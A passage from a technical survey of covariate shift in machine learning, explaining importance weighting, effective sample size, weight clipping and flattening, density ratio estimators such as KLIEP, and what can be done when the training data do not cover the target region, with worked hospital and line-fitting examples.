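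The choice also depends on how unequal the weights are. In *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, Feng, He and colleagues (2023) assumed a well-specified kernel class and covered many losses, including those for classification and for predicting quantiles. They found that if the weights are bounded, the unweighted fit converges at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite average square, the rate they guarantee for the unweighted fit is much slower. For a class built from a fixed number of functions, their bound on the squared error shrinks like n^(−1/3) for the unweighted fit and n^(−1) for a fit with clipped weights, ignoring logarithmic factors.

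Feng and colleagues' slow rate is only an upper limit on the error, so it need not conflict with the n^(−1) rate that Ge and colleagues obtained for unweighted fits without any bound on the weights. The limit is probably too pessimistic for a fixed number of functions. For richer kernel classes, however, Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright that unweighted fits can be suboptimal.

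Feng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with their theory. Weighted and unweighted fits had almost the same error in the simulation with bounded weights, and weighted fits had consistently lower error in the one with unbounded weights. However, the second simulation also moved the mean more than twice as far, measured in standard deviations of the source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unbounded weights. Feng and colleagues also trained classifiers on a dataset of 900 raisins, split so that one measurement was distributed differently in training and in use. Weighting clearly improved accuracy on the target, and clipping the weights improved it slightly more. They recommend clipped weights for real data in general, but one dataset with an artificial shift is limited evidence for such a broad recommendation.

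### The price of weighting

The *effective sample size* is a convenient summary of how much data the weights leave:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size n_eff equals n when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single example has nearly all the weight. Importance weights average 1 under the source distribution, so in a large sample n_eff is about n / E_p[w²]. In the earlier hospital example, the average squared weight is 0.9 × (5/9)² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones.

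The same average appears in the best-known guarantee for weighted training, from Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, that no weight exceeds M, and that there are K candidate models. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate f satisfies

R_q(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M (log K + log(1/δ)) / (3n) + √( 2 E_p[w²] (log K + log(1/δ)) / n ),

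where R̂_w(f) is its weighted average loss in training. The last term usually dominates, and it contains n only in the ratio n / E_p[w²], the effective sample size. With 10,000 records, 100 candidate models and δ = 5%, the hospital weights allow the true risk to exceed the training average by 0.068. Without any shift, the figure would be 0.039.

Cortes and colleagues connect E_p[w²] to the *Rényi divergence of order 2*, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the source:

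D₂(q‖p) = log₂ E_p[w²].

Every increase of 1 in this divergence halves the effective sample size. The resulting loss of accuracy is real, not just a weakness of the proof. If the class contains a model that is wrong on every input, then with a small fixed probability some model's weighted average is off by at least √((E_p[w²] − 1)/(4n)).

Bounded weights are a strong assumption. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without limit as x increases. The very large weights occur only at inputs very improbable under both distributions, and the average squared weight is 1.0025. Cortes and colleagues therefore also proved a guarantee that needs only a finite E_p[w²]. Its error term shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so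 halving it takes over six times as much data instead of four.

If E_p[w²] is infinite, weighting can fail. Cortes and colleagues showed this with points in a plane, labelled positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The candidate models were straight lines touching the circle. Half of the source points clustered around (0, 0) and half around (2, 0), while the target clusters were around (0, 0) and (0, 2). When the standard deviation of the source clusters was 0.75 times that of the target clusters, weighted training soon found a good line. When it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points and varied widely over the 40 runs.

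### The Gaussian case

Normal distributions show how quickly the effective sample size falls. Let the source be N(0, 1) and the target N(m, 1), so that only the mean moves. The ratio of the densities is

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2).

The average of exp(2mx) under the source is exp(2m²), so E_p[w²] = exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²). Weighting therefore reduces the effective sample size to a fraction exp(−m²) of the actual size. This fraction is 37% when the mean moves by one standard deviation and 1.8% when it moves by two. When it moves by three, 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about one.

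Small shifts in many inputs have the same effect, because the shares for independent inputs multiply. If each of ten inputs moves by half a standard deviation, the effective share is exp(−2.5), or 8%. This shift harms an unweighted fit much less if the model is right. In linear regression with d standard normal inputs, Ge and colleagues' trace is d plus the squared distance between the means. Here it rises from 10 to 12.5, so the unweighted fit needs only about a quarter more data than without the shift.

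A change in spread can be worse than a change in mean. Suppose that the source has variance s² and the target has variance t², with both means at zero. The average squared weight is the integral of q²/p, and apart from constants the integrand is

exp( −x² (1/t² − 1/(2s²)) ).

The integral is finite only if the bracket is positive, which means t² < 2s². *Once the target variance is at least twice the source variance, E_p[w²] is infinite.* The effective share stays fairly high until t² is close to this limit. With s² = 1 it is t√(2 − t²), which is 87% at t² = 1.5 and still 44% at t² = 1.9. The two clusters in Cortes and colleagues' experiment were on opposite sides of the limit. Their ratios of source to target standard deviation were 0.75, just above 1/√2, and 0.3, far below it.

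Cortes and colleagues describe a case beyond the limit, where the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target has one of 10. Although the source covers the centre of the target, the few training points far from the centre get weights that grow almost in proportion to the sample size. A handful of these points therefore determine which model is chosen, however large the sample.

The effective sample size computed from a dataset can hide this problem. It is never below 1, and it can be high simply because the sample happens to contain no extreme inputs. A low value is therefore a reliable warning, but a high value is reassuring only if the training inputs cover the target region.

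### Ways of softening the weights

People usually respond to large weights by making them less unequal, which trades some bias for less variance. *Flattening* replaces w with w^a for some exponent a between 0 and 1, where a = 0 gives ordinary training and a = 1 gives full weighting. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a threshold D with D. A *relative ratio* compares the target with a mixture of target and source,

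q(x) / (α q(x) + (1 − α) p(x)) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α),

and can never exceed 1/α. *Normalising* divides every weight by their sum.

In the Gaussian case, flattening trains the model for a target that has moved only part of the way, because multiplying the source density by w^a gives a normal distribution centred on am. The effective share becomes exp(−a²m²). For a shift of m = 2, the methods compare as follows.

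| Weights | Effective share of the sample | Centre of the distribution trained for | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.8% | 2.00 | none |
| Normalised | 1.8% | 2.00 | 1 |
| Flattened, a = 0.5 | 37% | 1.00 | none |
| Clipped at D = 10 | 15% | 1.56 | 10 |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 21% | 1.43 | 10 |

Flattening with an exponent that left an effective sample size of 15%, the same as clipping, would put the centre at only 1.37, and an exponent that left 21% would put it at 1.26. By this measure, clipping and relative ratios keep more of the shift than flattening does for the same effective sample size. Both are weak at the far end of the target. In this example, 44% of future inputs have a true weight above 10, and clipping gives them all the same weight.

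Normalising the weights doesn't make them less unequal, because it multiplies them all by the same constant. It therefore leaves the choice of model unchanged unless training includes a penalty term, whose relative strength then shifts. Normalising is more useful for estimating the risk. In the earlier sample with only 7 older patients out of 100, the weights add up to about 87, so a model with a loss of 1 on every patient would appear to have a risk of 0.87. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 100 corrects this to 1, but generally introduces a small bias. Cortes and colleagues showed that normalised and ordinary weights are nearly equivalent in large samples when E_p[w²] is finite.

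Clipping has good theoretical support. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that, with a threshold that rises at the right speed as data accumulate, kernel ridge regression can come arbitrarily close to its usual rate of convergence even if the weights are unbounded, provided all their moments are finite. Feng and colleagues suggest a threshold of √(n E_p[w²]), which is very high in practice. For m = 2 and 10,000 examples it is about 740, and most samples of that size contain no weight that large.

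Clipping at lower thresholds has a less certain effect. In Cortes and colleagues' experiment with the milder ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the result worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they result from estimation errors. They had more success with another method, which sorts the examples by weight into equal-sized groups and gives each example its group's average weight. Using a single group is the same as not weighting, and using many small groups comes close to full weighting. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with the original weights.

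All of these methods leave a weight of zero at zero. In the line-fitting example, where the weights are 5 inside the target region and 0 outside, an exponent of 0.5 changes the 5 to 2.24 but leaves the fitted line unchanged, as do clipping and relative ratios. Keeping some accuracy outside the region requires mixing part of the source distribution into the target, as described above. Mixing does little to reduce large weights, however. For the Gaussian shift of m = 2, a source share of λ = 0.1 raises the effective sample size only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

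### Choosing an exponent, or averaging over several

The best exponent depends on the amount of data. Suppose again that the truth is y = x² and the model is a straight line, but the source is N(0, 1), the target is N(1, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The table shows, again by a large-sample approximation, how much the fitted line's mean squared error on the target exceeds that of the best possible line.

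| Exponent a | Effective share | Excess error, n = 200 | Excess error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 57% | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.9 | 0.19 |

With 200 examples the best of these exponents is 0.75, and with 2,000 it is 1. Even an exponent of 0.5 removes most of the excess error. But computing such a table requires knowing the truth, so in practice people estimate the best exponent with an information criterion or weighted cross-validation. Both estimates can be unstable in small samples.

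Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid picking a single exponent for the importance weights. They fit a linear model at each of eleven exponents, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and average the coefficients. They choose each fit's share of the average by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference, on unlabelled target inputs, between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted fit. The second is a penalty that corrects for the noise in the fully weighted fit, which is nearly unbiased but noisy, so that staying close to it would also mean copying its noise.

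The analyst does not need to know in advance whether the model is misspecified. If it is, the error of the average approaches that of the best possible combination of the eleven fits. If it is well specified, the shares move towards the unweighted fit, provided the penalty grows with the sample size, for instance in proportion to log n. The proofs of both results assume bounded weights, squared loss and a linear model with a fixed number of terms.

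Zhang and colleagues tested the method on US birth records, predicting birth weight in 2024 from models trained on 2016 births. For each of 1,000 draws of small training samples, they recorded how far each method's mean squared error exceeded the best method's, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

| Method | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 150 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, log n penalty | 1.03 | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.051 |
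| One exponent, by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.234 | 0.105 | 0.070 |
| Unweighted | 1.12 | 0.261 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| Fully weighted | 1.42 | 0.349 | 0.183 | 0.099 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.347 | 0.182 | 0.097 |

Averaging was best throughout, but it may be more useful to know that the unweighted fit beat the fully weighted fit at every sample size. The gap between them narrowed as the samples grew, as expected if the linear model is slightly wrong. The differences are also small. With 200 records, averaging improved on the unweighted fit by less than 0.0004 squared kilograms. In the simulations with a misspecified model, the unweighted fit was again hard to beat when the data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell.

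### A rule of choice

A reasonable default is to start without weights and look for evidence that they are needed. One way is to fit the model with and without weights and compare the predictions in the target region. If the model is well specified, both fits estimate the same relation and should differ only by noise. In that case the unweighted fit is better. If the fits differ by more than noise can explain, the model is probably misspecified, and the next thing to try is a richer model, such as the quadratic instead of the line. Weighting is for cases where a richer model is not practical.

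The effective sample size then helps determine how strongly to weight. For a linear model with k coefficients, noise in the weighted fit adds roughly kσ²/n_eff to the mean squared error. Full weighting makes sense when this term is well below the squared error that misspecification causes in the target region. When the two are similar, an exponent on the weights between 0.5 and 1, or an average over exponents, is safer. When the noise term is much larger, the unweighted fit is likely to be more accurate despite its bias.

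Comparing the two fits is least reliable when the weights are very unequal, which is also when the comparison matters most. The weighted fit is then so noisy that either a large or a small difference could be due to chance. Errors in the estimated weights can also cause a difference, because they affect only the weighted fit. Agreement between the fits does not show that the relation of output to input is the same in use as in training, because both were trained on the same source data. The rule is about average error for models with far fewer parameters than examples, so it does not carry over directly to networks that can fit every training example whatever its weight.

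If even a moderate exponent leaves only a few effective examples per coefficient, changing the weights further will not help much. A small number of labelled examples from the target region would then improve the model more than any reweighting of the source data.

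## Estimating the weights and finding gaps in the training data

The importance weight q(x)/p(x) has to be estimated, because in practice nobody knows either density. People usually have the training set and a sample of inputs, without outcomes, from the place where they will use the model. This is enough to estimate the weights wherever the two samples contain similar inputs. If some target inputs resemble nothing in the training set, no weight can make up for the missing data, but most estimators still return weights that look ordinary.

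### Training a classifier to tell source from target

One common method turns the problem into classification. Pool the n_S source inputs and the n_T target inputs, mark each with the sample it came from, and train a classifier to predict the mark. Let s(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from the target sample. Near any x, the pooled data contain target and source inputs in the ratio n_T q(x) to n_S p(x), and the classifier's odds estimate this ratio. Correcting for the sample sizes gives the weight:

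ŵ(x) = (n_S / n_T) × s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

In the earlier hospital example, 90% of the training patients were under 40, compared with half of the receiving hospital's patients. Say the training hospital supplies 1,000 records and the receiving hospital supplies the ages of 500 patients.

| | Source inputs | Target inputs | s(x) | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 900 | 250 | 0.217 | 0.278 | 0.556 |
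| 40 and over | 100 | 250 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 5 |

These are the same weights as before, 5/9 and 5. Without the correction factor of 2, they would be half as large. This would not change the choice of model, but it would halve every estimate of the risk.

With two groups, the classifier can estimate the odds by counting the examples in each group. With continuous inputs, it needs a formula for how the odds vary. Logistic regression makes the logarithm of the odds a linear function of the inputs, which is exactly right for two normal distributions with the same variance, where log w(x) = mx − m²/2. If the variances differ, log w(x) also has an x² term, and the linear formula is least accurate in the tails, where the largest weights are.

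The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, not just its predicted labels. Raising s(x) from 0.99 to 0.999 changes no label but multiplies the weight by about ten. A flexible classifier may also memorise the source examples and give them all weights near zero, so it is safer to compute each example's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that example. If a classifier can separate new source and target inputs almost perfectly, that is a bad sign, because it means few training examples resemble the cases in use.

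### Matching averages and fitting the ratio directly

*Kernel mean matching* looks for weights that give the weighted source sample the same averages as the target sample. In the hospital example it is enough to match one average, the share of patients aged 40 or over. Continuous distributions can agree on a few averages and still differ, so the method matches a very large family of them at once, by means of a kernel K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. As Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, describe it, the weights minimise

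½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ wᵢ κᵢ,

where κᵢ is n_S/n_T times the total similarity of source input xᵢ to the target inputs. The κ term favours source examples that have many target inputs nearby. The double sum discourages piling weight onto source examples that are close together. Two constraints keep the average weight near 1 and every weight between 0 and a chosen limit.

*Direct ratio estimation* fits a function ŵ(x) instead of a separate weight for each example. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) proposed the best-known version, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. Because q(x) = w(x)p(x), any candidate ŵ gives an estimate ŵ(x)p(x) of the target density. KLIEP picks the ŵ that makes the observed target inputs most probable under this estimate. The factor p(x) is the same for every candidate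 and drops out, so KLIEP maximises the sum of log ŵ(x) over the target inputs while keeping the average of ŵ(x) over the source inputs equal to 1. For the two age groups, this means maximising 0.5 log a + 0.5 log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1, which again gives a = 5/9 and b = 5.

In practice, ŵ is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on target inputs, and the result depends strongly on their width. Narrow bumps make the weights fluctuate wildly, and wide ones smooth out the differences between them. With KLIEP, the width can be chosen by cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out target inputs. Kernel mean matching produces weights only at the training inputs, so its settings cannot be scored this way, and Sugiyama and colleagues regarded choosing them as an open problem.

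*Least-squares importance fitting* minimises the average squared difference between a candidate g(x) and the true weight. This sounds impossible when the true weight is unknown, but the square expands to

½ E_p[(g − w)²] = ½ E_p[g²] − E_p[w g] + constant,

and by the importance-weighting identity the middle term E_p[w g] is just E_q[g], the average of g over target inputs. Both remaining averages can be computed from the two samples. Lu and colleagues also give a variant whose solution is a single matrix formula, which makes it fast.

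### Why two separate density estimates do badly

The obvious alternative, estimating p and q separately and dividing, magnifies errors wherever the source density p is low. If p(x) is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the error is tiny for density estimation, but it doubles the weight.

The densities can also be much more complicated than their ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues drew source inputs from a standard normal distribution in up to 20 dimensions, and shifted the mean of only the first coordinate for the target. The true weight then depends on one coordinate, while each density depends on all of them. With 100 source and 1,000 target inputs, the error from estimating each density and dividing rose sharply with the number of dimensions. KLIEP's error was significantly smaller, and also smaller than that of a logistic classifier. The comparison with the classifier is slightly unfair, because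 the researchers used Gaussian bumps as its features, when plain linear logistic regression has exactly the right form for this problem.

They then tried nine regression and classification datasets with an artificial covariate shift and 100 training examples each. They deliberately used predictive models that were too simple, so that weighting could improve them. The average test error, divided by that of unweighted training, was 0.95 with KLIEP, 0.98 with kernel mean matching at the best reported kernel width and 1.20 at the worst, and 1.07 with either the logistic classifier or separate densities. KLIEP's average improvement was small compared with the variation between repetitions, which had a standard deviation of about 0.35, but its relative error was below 1 on all nine datasets. Separate densities did worse than no weighting on seven of the nine.

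Bad weights can do this because errors in estimating the weights carry over into the trained model, as Lu and colleagues point out. Training with ŵ fits the model to the distribution ŵ(x)p(x) instead of q(x). If the estimated weight for older patients is 4 instead of 5 and the average weight is still 1, the model is fitted for a hospital where 40% of patients are 40 or over, instead of 50%. With losses between 0 and 1, a model's estimated risk could be off by up to 0.1. A quick check is to compute the weighted average of each input over the training set and compare it with the average in the target sample. A clear difference means that the weights are wrong, but a match only shows that those averages agree.

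### Weights with no upper limit

Most theory about estimated weights assumes that they have an upper limit, which fails even for two normal distributions with different means. For kernel methods this is a real obstacle, because the functions in their classes are all bounded. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around it in three steps:

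1. Estimate the relative ratio φ(x) described earlier, which has an upper limit of 1/α.
2. Cap the estimate slightly below 1/α, at the value that corresponds to a weight of D.
3. Convert it back with w(x) = (1 − α)φ(x) / (1 − αφ(x)).

With α = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.8 converts to a weight of 9, 1.9 to a weight of 19, and 1.98 to a weight of 99. A small error in φ near its limit therefore becomes a large error in the weight. The cap D limits this error, and it rises as the samples grow so that the method can eventually estimate weights of any size.

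The guarantee requires φ to be smooth and E_p[w^m], a moment of the weight, to be finite for some m above 2. With n unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the bound on the error of the weights scales as n^(−r(1 − 4/m)), where r lies between 1/4 and 1/2 depending on the smoothness. The bound shrinks as n grows only if m is above 4, which rules out some mild shifts. For example, if the source is uniform on [0, 1] and the target has density 0.7x^(−0.3), the effective sample size is still 82% of the actual one, but E_p[w^m] is infinite from m = 10/3 upwards, so the bound never shrinks.

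If all moments are finite, regression with the estimated weights converges at close to the best possible rate, provided there are far more unlabelled inputs than labelled examples. For the roughest φ that the theory allows, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow as the square of the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples would need a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution. Liu and colleagues argue that unlabelled data are often cheap, which is true of web text but less so of data from hospital patients. The result also assumes that the kernel class contains the true relation, which is the case where weighting is needed least. Liu and colleagues leave the misspecified case open and report no experiments.

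### Weighting in a learned latent space

Weights are also easier to estimate when they depend on fewer variables. A shift in an input makes the weights more unequal even if that input has no effect on the outcome. In the earlier Gaussian example, shifting ten inputs by half a standard deviation each cut the effective sample size to 8%. If only one of the ten affects the outcome, weights based on that input alone give an effective sample size of 78%.

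In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) try to learn which information matters. They first train a network on labelled source data to compress each input into a *latent representation*, a short list of numbers strongly related to the outcome. They then train a source-versus-target classifier on the representations and convert its odds into weights. Finally, they use these weights to fit a predictor that takes only the representation as input.

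The explicit convergence rates assume that the learned representation is *sufficient*, meaning that once it is known, the original input gives no further information about the outcome. They also assume that the weights in the original space lie between two fixed positive limits. If the prediction and weight-estimation samples are similar in size and all the functions are equally smooth, the bound on the excess risk shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the representation and β measures smoothness. Weighting in the original space replaces d with the number of input variables. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in 2 dimensions and about 4,000 times as much in 20.

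The experiments compare four variants by their accuracy on the target, in percent.

| Dataset | Latent weights | Original-space weights, learned features | No weights, learned features | Original-space weights, no learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (synthetic) | 97.0 | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Moon (synthetic) | 91.1 | 81.6 | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| Blood | 74.4 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 50.6 |
| Breast cancer | 92.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 89.1 |
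| Haberman | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Office-Caltech (photographs) | 68.9 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 37.0 |

Latent weights did best on every dataset. On Moon, weights from the original space were worse than none. On the photographs, learning features helped far more than the choice of space for computing the weights. When the networks started from features already learned on a large image collection, unweighted training reached 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% on three of the four target collections, against 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% for latent weighting, which won only on the fourth. The experiments used flattened weights, which the convergence theorems do not cover. The method looks most useful when there are many irrelevant inputs and no good features to start from.

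### Where no weight exists

All these guarantees require the source distribution to cover the target. Suppose now that 20% of the receiving hospital's patients are over 65, with 40% in each of the two younger groups, while the training hospital has 900 patients under 40, 100 aged 40 to 65 and nobody older. The true weights are 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the younger groups. For patients over 65 the ratio would be 0.2/0, and there is no training example to attach it to. The risk in use is

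R_q(f) = E_p[w(x) L(x)] + 0.2 × (average loss over patients above 65),

and weighted training minimises only the first term. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, proved that with missing support the weighted risk is too low for every model, as long as losses are always positive.

In principle, the weights show how large the gap is. They average 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.8, and the shortfall from 1 is the share of patients the training data doesn't cover. But KLIEP forces the average to be 1, and kernel mean matching keeps it close to 1. If the three age groups were treated as separate categories and the average was held at exactly 1, both methods would return weights of 5/9 and 5, the same as for a hospital with no patients over 65.

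Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, choose the weights that bring the source sample closest to the target sample, measured by how far probability has to move. This gives a nearest-neighbour estimator, in which each target input passes its share of the weight to the nearest source input. If 1,000 training inputs lie between 0 and 0.7 and all the target inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, the rightmost training example gets a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 get zero. The weights can be computed even when the source and target inputs don't overlap, which Lang and colleagues count as an advantage of their distance, but their guarantees assume that the source support contains the target support.

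*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts (2025)* notes that the same assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. When it fails, nobody can check whether covariate shift holds in the gap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts (2026)* explains that the source data do not determine how output relates to input outside their support, so there is no defined source relation from which to estimate how far the relation in use departs.

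### Positive probability and usable coverage

The weight is defined wherever the source density is positive, but training also requires examples there. If 0.1% of source inputs fall in the target region, the support condition can hold, and the weights there will average about 1,000. A training set of 1,000 examples will then contain one such input on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

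It therefore makes sense to look for gaps in the sample itself, for instance by counting the training examples within some distance of each target input and reporting the share of target inputs that have too few. Checking one variable at a time can miss a gap. A hospital may have plenty of patients over 60 and plenty of stays longer than a month, but no patient over 60 who stayed that long. With many input variables, nearly every case is far from every other, and the result depends on which differences add most to the distance. Fang and colleagues note that standard tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution will be positive for any shift, with or without a gap, so a positive result doesn't show that there is one.

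### A line fitted short of the target region

In this example, we again fit a straight line to the curve y = x², but the 1,000 training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.7. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model will be used near x = 1. No importance weights exist for this target. One could instead weight the training data closest to it, say the inputs from 0.6 to 0.7.

The unweighted line is 0.7x − 0.082, which predicts 0.62 at x = 1, where the curve equals 1. The line fitted to the edge band is 1.3x − 0.422 and predicts 0.88, so weighting cuts the bias from 0.38 to 0.12. It also raises the standard deviation of the prediction from about 0.011 to 0.10. Only about 143 examples are left, in a band 0.1 wide, and x = 1 is 0.35 from the centre of that band, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. The typical total error still falls from 0.38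 to about 0.16, so weighting the edge seems to have worked.

That conclusion depends on the curve continuing as x² beyond x = 0.7. If the curve instead stays flat at 0.49 from there, the training data have the same distribution and each method fits the same models as before, but the ranking of the methods reverses.

| Fit | Prediction at x = 1 | Standard deviation | Bias if the curve continues | Bias if it goes flat |
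|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, unweighted | 0.62 | 0.011 | −0.38 | +0.13 |
| Line, weighted to [0.6, 0.7] | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.12 | +0.39 |
| Quadratic, unweighted | 1.00 | 0.035 | 0 | +0.51 |

The quadratic was the best choice whenever the data covered the region, but now it is either exactly right on average or the worst of the three. The standard deviations do not help in choosing, because they measure only the effect of noise, and the unweighted line has the smallest one in both cases. We could test extrapolation up to 0.7 by holding out the band from 0.6 to 0.7 and predicting it from the rest of the data, but the result would be the same for both curves.

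### What covariate shift cannot guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this difficulty is not specific to lines or to weighting. They considered any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, but no target labels. They asked which of three assumptions would guarantee an error close to that of the best candidate model on the target:

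- *Covariate shift*: the relation of label to input is the same in both distributions.
- *Similar inputs*: the two distributions give nearly the same probability to every set of inputs on which two candidate models could disagree.
- *A good joint model*: some candidate has a low error on both distributions.

Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier result that similar inputs and a good joint model are together enough, even for ordinary ERM. They show that covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough, by constructing problems for each combination where, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some labelling gives an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

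The proof that covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough uses points on a fine grid. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. For the threshold models in the example, the two distributions are almost indistinguishable. Two labelling rules are possible. Both give 0 to the odd points, but one gives 0 to the even points and the other gives 1. Each rule satisfies covariate shift, and the algorithm receives identical data under both. Any prediction that is right about an even point under one rule is wrong under the other, so the algorithm's error rates on the target under the two rules add up to 1.

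Two of their examples apply this to reweighting. Source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, and target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The candidate models predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary ERM puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies the source inputs above 0.9. Weighted ERM puts it at 1. If the target labels are 1, weighted ERM is right on every target input and ordinary ERM is wrong on every one. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed. As described, the second case violates the covariate shift assumption, because source examples between 0.9 and 1 have label 1, but the odd-and-even construction restores it.

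These results only concern worst cases. The proofs rely on disjoint supports and on a relation that is free to alternate between neighbouring points, which few real relations do. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving the missing points a very small source probability would leave their examples essentially unchanged. Weighted training would then work with enough data, but no fixed amount would be enough for all such problems. The results are therefore consistent with the guarantees for bounded weights. The theorems do show that assuming covariate shift is not enough to justify trusting a model where it had no usable training data. Assuming a smooth relation as well would deal with the gaps between neighbouring grid points, but not with the gap from 0.7 to 1.

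### Adding labelled examples from the gap

Fang and colleagues designed *generalised importance weighting* for targets that extend beyond the source support. It needs a small set of labelled examples from the target distribution. The method splits this set into examples inside the source support and examples outside it, and minimises

α × (weighted loss on the source data) + (1 − α) × (average loss on the outside examples),

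where α is the share of the labelled target examples that fall inside. The weights only have to match the source data to the inside part of the target, where they exist. In the hospital with 20% of patients over 65, α would be 0.8, the weights would be 5/9 and 5, and a few labelled patients over 65 would supply the second term. If the source covers the whole target, α is 1 and the method is the same as ordinary importance weighting.

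To make the split, Fang and colleagues briefly train a network on the source data and use its internal features to describe each input. They then fit a one-class support vector machine to the source features to learn a boundary around them. Target examples beyond this boundary count as outside the source data.

The simplest test uses a two-by-two grid of squares. The training set has 200 points from the two squares on the left. The target covers all four squares, with one labelled example in each. When the labels on the right match those on the left, ordinary importance weighting does very well. When the labels on the right are swapped, its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the generalised method still does well. Training on the four labelled points alone is unsatisfactory in both cases, so the training data help even when they are misleading about half the target.

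In the larger tests, the training images covered only part of the target. One training set had only the digits 0 to 3 when the target had all ten, another had only red digits when the target also had green and blue ones, and a third had only two of the five kinds of object in each of twenty categories. The generalised method was usually the most accurate. It used two labelled target examples per digit, but ten for each of the 100 kinds of object, or 1,000 in all. Mistaking outside examples for inside ones did more harm than the opposite mistake, because it brings the method closer to ordinary weighting. The researchers created all these gaps themselves and made them large and clear-cut. A real gap may be harder to find, and a few labelled examples will represent it less well if the cases in it vary a lot.

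### What to do about a gap

Labelling new data is the best remedy where possible, and a few points may be enough. In the line example, a single observation at x = 1 would nearly settle whether the curve continues or goes flat, since the two possibilities differ there by five times the standard deviation of the noise. A new line fitted to twenty labelled points spread evenly over [0.8, 1] would have a typical error of about 0.045 at x = 1 if the curve continues. The edge-weighted line, fitted to points below 0.7, had a typical error of 0.16.

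If new labels are too expensive or too slow to get, the hospital can restrict the model to certain patients, for instance those up to 65. The training data then cover the new target distribution, and the weights of 5/9 and 5, which were misleading for the whole hospital, are correct. However, a fifth of the patients get no prediction.

When the boundary is less obvious than an age limit, the model can abstain on any input that is too far from the training data and refer it to a person. This decision could be based on a boundary like the one Fang and colleagues use, with a threshold that rejects, say, 1% of held-out source inputs. That fixes the rate of unnecessary referrals but doesn't show how many uncovered inputs the model still accepts. Measuring that requires some labelled cases from outside the training data.

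The remaining option is to extrapolate and state the assumption that justifies it. Suppose we know that the curve has height 0.49 and slope 1.4 at x = 0.7. If an expert on the subject knows only that the slope stays between 0 and 2, the curve's value at x = 1 lies between 0.49 and 1.09. If the expert also knows that the slope never falls and rises by at most 2 per unit of x, the value lies between 0.91 and 1.00. The edge-weighted line predicts 0.88, which is possible under the first assumption but too low under the second.

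## Training a neural network on a weighted loss

In the line-fitting examples, weighting reduced errors in one region by allowing larger errors in another. But many neural networks have more parameters than there are training examples and can fit every example, so there are no training errors left to trade off. Weighted training can then produce nearly the same network as ordinary training, however different the source and target distributions are.

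### Networks that fit every training example

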